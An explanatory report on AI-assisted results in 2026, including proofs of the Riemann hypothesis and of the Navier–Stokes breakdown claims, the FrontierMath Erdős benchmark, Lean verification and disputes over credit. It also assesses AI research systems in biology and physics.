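In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science. Its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many.

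### Zeros of the zeta function

Later in August, Anthropic announced a result on the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Over several decades, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros are on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent.

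In 1973 Hugh Montgomery studied the gaps between pairs of zeros and showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least two-thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with other zeros. Other mathematicians had recently removed that assumption from much of his method. Claude's new step was to treat the sum over pairs of zeros as a problem in linear algebra, which yields two-thirds without the assumption. A better weighting of the pairs raises this to 67.2 percent. No other weighting improves on that figure, so the same argument cannot reach 100 percent. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

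Anthropic describes the work as one 54-hour conversation between a person and a coordinating copy of Claude. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It wrote instructions for other copies and usually predicted what each would find. It also made them test their ideas on similar functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, so any argument that "proved" the hypothesis for one of those functions had to contain a mistake. This account explains the human and machine roles more fully than OpenAI's account of the unit-distance proof, but one successful session doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge superseded the bound in November by releasing a machine-checked proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude.

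### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released on 1 September, provides the clearest figures on how often AI systems solve important open problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still unsolved on his site, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimates that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

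GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 2.9 percent, and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's success rate is wide, from about 0.4 to 10 percent. If each of the 66 failed attempts cost the full $300, the run cost $20,265, including $465 for the two successes. That is about $10,000 per solution.

The actual cost was higher because Epoch AI did not yet know Astra's prices when it ran the test. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The extra spending also let Astra solve problem 1, for $405, but that solution did not count towards the score. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000, or more than $12,000 for each of its three solutions.

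Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra's total rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The cheapest success on each problem cost $317 on average, so counting only those five attempts would underestimate the cost of a solution by a factor of about 140. The failures included 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures.

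Problem 1 was one of the oldest on the site, dating from 1931. The problem is to find n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. For n = 4, the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8) work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are values of n for which the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

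Requiring Lean probably lowered the scores, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in code. OpenAI's unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. Even so, GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, solved none of the 68 conjectures, so the models of 2025 would very likely have solved none either.

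Solutions came quickly after the first run. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month.

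## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November, AI companies and mathematicians working with AI announced solutions to two more. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and the other is the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question in mathematics.

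### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small drop as it moves. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

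In 1934 Jean Leray proved that these equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he could not show that the solutions stay smooth. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a singularity would mean the equations stop describing the fluid at that point.

A rough calculation shows why the question was hard. Suppose a ball of fluid of radius r moves at speed v. Its energy is proportional to v²r³, so if the radius halves while the speed doubles, the energy halves. Limited energy therefore doesn't prevent the speed from growing without limit. Viscosity resists this growth with a strength of about νv/r², while the term that concentrates the motion, (u·∇)u, is about v²/r. Both terms grow eightfold each time the radius halves and the speed doubles, so neither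 clearly dominates.

The Clay Institute asked for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating, like tiles | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating, like tiles | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |

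On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that one of its internal systems had proved C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand while it spins faster and faster. Its speed becomes infinite after a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

Anyone can write down a motion that reaches infinite speed and define the outside force f as whatever would produce it, but normally that force becomes infinite too, which C and D forbid. The agents had to find a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

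OpenAI did not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls this the clearest sign of how OpenAI rates the result against the formal criteria, and identifies the outside force as the main issue. But statement C explicitly allows a force, and OpenAI maintains that its proof resolves the problem. Its decision not to claim the prize could just as well reflect the dispute over credit that began the same day. Many mathematicians would still have preferred an answer without a force, because it would show that a fluid can break down by its own motion alone.

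### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI had been training the model behind the proof since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on every one still open and a few other important questions. They organised it into groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

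The agents also tried easier problems, including the same breakdown question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours for a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

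A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The concentrated effort that followed the Euler result lasted at most about 38 of those hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

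OpenAI is unusually clear about what people contributed. They chose the problems, decided which one looked most promising and arranged for ideas to spread between groups. OpenAI does not mention any mathematical step supplied by a person. Its account covers only six problems, the open Millennium problems, of which the agents solved one. The other five, including the Riemann hypothesis, received less effort after the researchers moved agents away from them.

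### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They were working together independently of their employers and used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof also used this approach. Córdoba told the magazine that the two of them were "a little bit in shock".

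Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Lean had confirmed their proof by then, but Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI turned to the forced version of Navier–Stokes only after hearing about their work. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

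OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but concedes that it cannot rule this out.

The disagreement affects how much credit the agents deserve for the discovery. Gowers, writing about the unit-distance proof, judged difficulty by how many hints an expert would need, and "look for a breakdown under a smooth force" would be a valuable hint. According to OpenAI, the groups that worked on C and D received a version of it in their instructions. But the hint was far from a solution, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on such problems for years and obtained breakdowns only with rough forces. A leak also doesn't easily explain the agents' Euler result, because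 it needed no force and the pair had not proved such a result.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper claiming that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down with no outside force. The flow must start with some smooth motion, since a fluid at rest would stay at rest. This result would be stronger than OpenAI's because it would refute one of the two positive statements and also prove a negative one, with f set to zero, but it is less secure for now. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported shortly afterwards that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a set of computed data, which the pair had yet to release, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

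### Seven hundred manuscripts in October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the total at 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so those remain claims until specialists have checked them.

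A total of 722 also shows little about the model's success rate or the importance of what it proved. Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures are a better measure because he chose them before the release. The release probably supplied many of the 17 solutions known by the end of October.

The October work also contributed to Alpöge's later work on the Riemann hypothesis. His timeline of that work starts with a result about "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

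### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. About 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 percent of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral predicts how many primes there are up to a given number. For a million it predicts about 78,630, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of such errors depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which also featured in Claude's result of August. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is

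ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers by a standard method. It has easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The vertical line in Riemann's hypothesis is where the real part is 1/2, and every other zero should lie on it. If so, the error in the count of primes up to x is always less than √x × ln x / 8π once x exceeds a few thousand. For a million, that limit is about 550.

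A single zero with real part 0.9 would allow errors of roughly x^0.9, so the estimate of how many primes there are up to 10²⁰ could be wrong by about 10¹⁸ instead of about 10¹⁰. Computers had checked a huge number of zeros and found them all on the line, but checking could never rule out an exception further up. Hundreds of published theorems assume the hypothesis, and many others assume a generalised version about related functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

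### Alpöge's part and Claude's

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, and that the method also covered the generalised version. He attached the proof in Lean but no human-readable paper.

Alpöge says he set the direction of the work. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m, which is a strong bound when m is large.

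One checks that a zero repeats by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have none. Alpöge writes that he saw how to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, one of them "already new and shocking", and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. This led the two of them to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero.

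From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". His main example is Claude's suggestion that, to study the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. He expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments. In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

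Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* counts 20 dated steps in the note, from 6 October to 16 November. Almost everything known about who took which step comes from Alpöge. He did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and he published no procedure for repeating the work. He also works for Anthropic, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq the day before, after raising about $81 billion, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical reading of it. Anyone can check the proof by running the code, but the company's interest is a reason for caution about his praise of Claude, which nobody outside the company can verify.

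Some evidence suggests that Alpöge's own part was large. In August, Anthropic explained that Claude had been asked to tackle the Riemann hypothesis itself, could not resolve it, and produced its partial result as a by-product. OpenAI's agents also failed to solve it in September. Alpöge and Claude succeeded after he chose an analogy to pursue and OpenAI published a relevant new idea, although a better model may also have helped. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

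### What a Lean check guarantees

The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could read all of it, so its acceptance depended on software.

Lean uses a large program to translate what a person or model has written into a very simple logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the few assumptions that mathematics starts from. Errors in the large program do not matter much, because the kernel rejects any faulty step that results. The model's reliability does not matter either, because the kernel would have rejected any wrong argument Claude wrote along the way.

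Lean's kernel cannot check whether the theorem proved is the intended one. Aristotle's solution to Erdős problem 124 passed Lean but answered an easier question than Erdős had intended. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* answers them for this proof.

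- **Is the statement correct?** Alpöge did not write it. He used a definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described over a year earlier. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function is infinite at that point and Lean requires some value for it anyway.
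- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Andrew Sutherland rebuilt the proof on an isolated machine, and his 61.6-gigabyte file matched the others byte for byte.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A tool called comparator confirmed that it does. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped the hypothesis itself in as an assumption.
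- **Does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Lean's kernel has had faults before. Several checkers that other people had written independently also accepted the proof, and one of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct", they wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They added that two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

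Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had undetected faults. A mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would also matter, but specialists had reviewed the definition. Sutherland also tested for such a mistake by checking whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was about zero.

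The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was already written in Lean, so it could be checked by computer in a day. Most long proofs receive weaker confirmation. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of work, twelve referees could say only that they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

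The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No solution announced in 2026 could therefore win the prize before late 2028, so the listing is not evidence of doubt about the proof.

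### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the generalised hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years. He aimed to prove it for a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof covers. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, had been reading drafts for months, and they expected to need another year. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford put the unfinished 940-page manuscript online. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad said that if they had kept quiet, people would have come to believe such work requires AI.

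Conrad called the approach credible and without major gaps. Masullo himself said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Page 522 still contains a note to formulate and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. Within about eight hours of publication, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Vakil declined to comment on whether the strategy was correct.

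The manuscript is not yet a proof, so it cannot show that a person would have solved the problem without AI. If Masullo can repair it, it will show that a person was close to solving it without AI. He had avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without credit. Axios sees the same problem in the Navier–Stokes dispute, which raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work.

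### A proof that nobody understood

Over about a year and a half before the announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but no person could understand. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the replies. Buzzard imagined a billion lines that define one function after another without explaining why, and found the idea funny. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said a proof nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could take it apart piece by piece.

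Daniel Litt distinguished between two reasons a proof might be unintelligible. Mathematicians could work through a proof that was badly explained, with AI to help them, but a proof too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime would only make them surer of something they already believed.

At first, Alpöge's proof looked hopeless. Only one of the 175,187 files contained comments, and he had written that a version in ordinary mathematical language would run to more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code was long, but much of it turned out to be unnecessary.

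Volunteers who analysed it found that the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest developed the supporting theory, much of it established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Deleting unused parts removed at most 8 percent. On 25 November Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts that the division into files had hidden, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave directions and advice.

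Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon outlined the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The proof connects the primes with elliptic curves, a family of equations that number theorists have studied for over a century. It constructs objects that are divisible by very high powers but limited in size. To take a simple case, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so showing that it is smaller proves that it is zero. The proof thus uses divisibility in the way that Stepanov used repeated zeros.

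These developments suggest that the proof was badly explained rather than beyond human understanding, but they do not show that anyone understands it yet. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his account, which was 265 pages long on 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several steps. Two other accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full by the end of the month.

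Conrad objected to the way Alpöge published, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Mathematicians normally accept that whoever claims a theorem also has to explain it, and Alpöge left much of that work to others. Alpöge had already written in his note that he felt guilty about this but thought it would have been worse to publish an unreadable text by a machine. The result also gave his critics something to work with, and within ten days they had a confirmed theorem, a much shorter proof and an outline of the main idea. If he had waited until he mastered the subject, all three might have been delayed by years.

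His choice may become common practice. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that researchers were starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone could follow. Buckmaster, by contrast, held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting such work as progress in mathematics, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, and other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to protect a profession.

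Before the certification, James Maynard had put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent. He distinguishes establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true, and TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that he wants the essential ideas isolated from the mass of code. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had made a similar point in the earlier interviews, citing the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. That proof works through a huge number of cases, and half a century later there is still no conceptually clear proof.

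How much an explanation matters depends on what people want from the proof. The hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional at once, whether or not anyone can follow the argument. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hopes for "something like a Rosetta Stone", a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are so far only partly linked. He told Scientific American that this requires a proof that is understood as well as correct.

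### Solving the problem and asking it

If the claim is read in the third way, as being about open problems, these two results settle it for the systems of autumn 2026. Both problems were open, and many of the best mathematicians of the past century had tried to solve them. OpenAI reported a Lean check of its Navier–Stokes proof, and outsiders checked the Riemann proof with unusual care. Neither result shows that a 2025 model could have done the same, and GPT-5.5's failure on Bloom's much easier conjectures makes that very unlikely.

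The Navier–Stokes case is fair evidence that AI systems now outdo the best mathematicians at solving a stated problem. Agents produced the proof under light direction, though with millions of dollars' worth of computing and after people had developed a promising approach. The Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence because an expert and a model solved it together, and nobody knows whether either could have done so alone.

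The fourth reading, new theory, also requires someone to pose new questions. The systems posed none, since Riemann posed his in 1859 and the Clay Institute had written the exact statements for Navier–Stokes. They may have come closer to creating new concepts. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. From Rubinstein's outline, the proof looks like a new connection. The use of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros might also turn out to be a new concept, but Alpöge says it grew out of an analogy he had chosen. Understanding AI says it is too early to tell whether the ideas will be useful elsewhere.

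The method that succeeded here also depends on a checker, which a new scientific theory does not have. Tao discussed the history of astronomy in the March interview that Patel published in *Terence Tao*. Copernicus's model, which put the Sun at the centre of the planets' circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. A program that scored theories by how accurately they predicted positions would have rejected the better theory until Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses more than sixty years later.

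## Reported discoveries in physics and biology

A correct proof settles a mathematical question, but a theory in physics can be free of mistakes and still be false, because it also has to match what people observe. Science 2.0 illustrates this with general relativity. Einstein's theory gave the right value for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, without any adjustment to make it fit. But astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so physicists also wanted a new prediction. The theory predicted that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggests, and astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919.

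Explaining a known result is even weaker evidence when an AI system does it. The result may have been in the training data, and the developers may have tried many theories before publishing the one that fitted. According to Science 2.0, a numerical prediction would be more convincing if somebody had recorded it before the experiment.

In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a rigorous existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Peter Woit of Columbia University looked through the 1,147 pages after their release a month later. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. The construction is based on a group of symmetries called SU(5), and Woit points out in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* (2026) that experiments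 ruled out SU(5) theories long ago. Even if the proof is correct, the theory does not describe our world.

Biologists can often test a hypothesis within weeks. But the first test usually uses cells in a dish, and most drugs that work there later fail in patients.

### Google's Co-Scientist

In February 2025 Google presented Co-Scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses for scientists to test. The agents all run on Gemini 2.0 but have different instructions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and a Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates. A Reflection agent reviews the drafts for errors and novelty, and a Proximity agent groups similar ones so the system can drop duplicates.

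A Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It takes two hypotheses, simulates a debate about their merits, picks a winner and adjusts both ratings by the Elo system, which comes from chess. A chess player rated A should beat one rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. An Evolution agent rewrites or combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament too. A Meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents.

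Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings the longer the system ran. On 15 problems set by seven biomedical researchers, they eventually rated above the researchers' own best guesses. But these ratings reflect only a language model's choices between hypotheses. When the researchers themselves scored the answers to 11 of the problems, they gave Co-Scientist an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They preferred it to three other AI systems, but the comparison included no human proposals.

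Laboratory tests are better evidence. Google's team used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top thirty suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment.

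The team then asked for drugs that nobody had linked to this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the same effect took 180 nanomolar in non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues see this 18-fold gap as a possible treatment window. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would harm the control cells first. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says the evidence justifies only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that had some support in cell experiments.

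### The phage-DNA case

The best-known Co-Scientist result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a shell for its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but no tail. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that the shells can pick up tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

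Before publishing this, the group gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation. No published paper contained the answer, so the system could not simply have copied it.

However, a 2023 paper from Penadés's laboratory on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails already contained most of the answer. The missing idea was that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. This was a useful step that the researchers had not seen at first, but it was a small one for a system with access to the earlier paper. The researchers had also chosen a question that they knew had a good answer, which avoided the usual risk of working on the wrong problem. The system produced only a hypothesis in the two days, and the group's own experiments showed that it was true.

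### Robin and the "months of work" from Kosmos

FutureHouse, the organisation that found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, tried to automate more of the research cycle with a system called Robin. Robin proposes a hypothesis, suggests experiments, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next experiments, while people do the laboratory work. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows the debris shed by light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed strengthening this process with ROCK inhibitors, a known class of drug.

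Of the compounds tested, ripasudil increased the swallowing most. Doctors in Japan already use it to treat glaucoma. According to *Robin* (2025), other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, but nobody had suggested them for the dry form on these grounds. The paper also describes the system's hypotheses as a synthesis of ideas already in the literature, and says the data-analysis agent depended heavily on instructions written by specialists. The evidence is limited to a better response from cells in culture, and a clinical trial would be needed to show whether the drug slows the loss of sight.

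Kosmos, a later system from some of the same people, starts with a data set and a research goal that a scientist chooses. In a run of about 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code and produces a report that links each statement to its evidence. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) had independent scientists check a sample of the statements, and the scientists judged 79.4 percent accurate. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* breaks the figure down by type of statement, with 85.5 percent accuracy for those based on data analysis, 82.1 percent for those based on the literature and around 60 percent for those that combined findings across fields.

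The last group matters most because discoveries usually come from combining findings. Errors also accumulate, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If errors are independent, an argument that needs ten such statements has a 0.794¹⁰, or about 10 percent, chance of being sound. A scientist given such a report therefore has to check all of it.

The claim that one Kosmos run does months of work is based on estimates by scientists who used it, which averaged six months of their own research time. Nobody timed a person doing the same task. The users may have been counting all the reading and coding in the run, much of which an expert would have skipped. Of the seven findings that Mitchener and colleagues highlight, three matched results that people had already reached in preprints or unpublished manuscripts, and they present the other four as new.

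### GPT-5 in the laboratory

OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which contains the careful account of the Erdős literature search, also describes work in physics and biology. The contributions are small. Air Street Press describes them as intermediate steps that specialists accepted as correct and sometimes found useful, and says people still supplied the intuition and judged the results.

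The immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 an unpublished chart showing how immune cells had changed after a chemical treatment. Within minutes, it suggested a mechanism his team had missed and an experiment that supported it. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked it to find the hidden symmetries of an equation about black holes, which he had recently worked out himself. He told Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* that GPT-5 reproduced one of his best papers in 30 minutes. It failed at first and succeeded only after a simpler warm-up problem, and choosing the right warm-up is much easier for someone who already knows the answer.

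### A formula for gluons

Lupsasca joined OpenAI in autumn 2025. In January 2026 he invited his former supervisor, Andrew Strominger of Harvard University, to bring a hard problem to the company. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that he chose one that he and his colleagues could state clearly but had failed to solve (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026).

The problem was about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is. Each gluon spins either along its direction of motion (plus) or against it (minus). When exactly one gluon is minus and there are more than three gluons, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is normally zero, because its formula contains as a factor the square of one gluon's momentum, which is zero for a particle without mass.

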